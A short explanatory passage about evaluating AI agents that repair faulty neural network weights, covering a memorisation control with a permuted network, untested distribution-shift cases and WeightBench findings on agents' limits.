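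Both of these networks are public, so an agent might recognise a fault because it remembers what the weights should look like. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) found that a language model reading weights without running the network relied on simple arithmetic and prior expectations. Li and colleagues tested whether their agent relied on memory by using an unpublished version of their segmentation network with its internal channels rearranged. The agent still repaired 8 of 9 faulty models, so it did not depend on remembered values, though it may have used general knowledge of how such networks usually look.

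A harder test would give the agent a fault-free classifier and pictures from a real distribution shift. Fog or pencil lines also change a network's feature statistics, so the agent could mistake the shift for a fault and edit a working network. The study paired its fault-free classifiers only with ordinary photographs. Agents did make the opposite mistake when, after repairing one of two faults, they attributed the remaining loss to noise or a shift in the data. On the 42 tasks in *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), leading agents could not yet tell an impossible edit from a difficult one, so an agent asked to make a classifier recognise sketches may not notice when the network lacks the features to do it.
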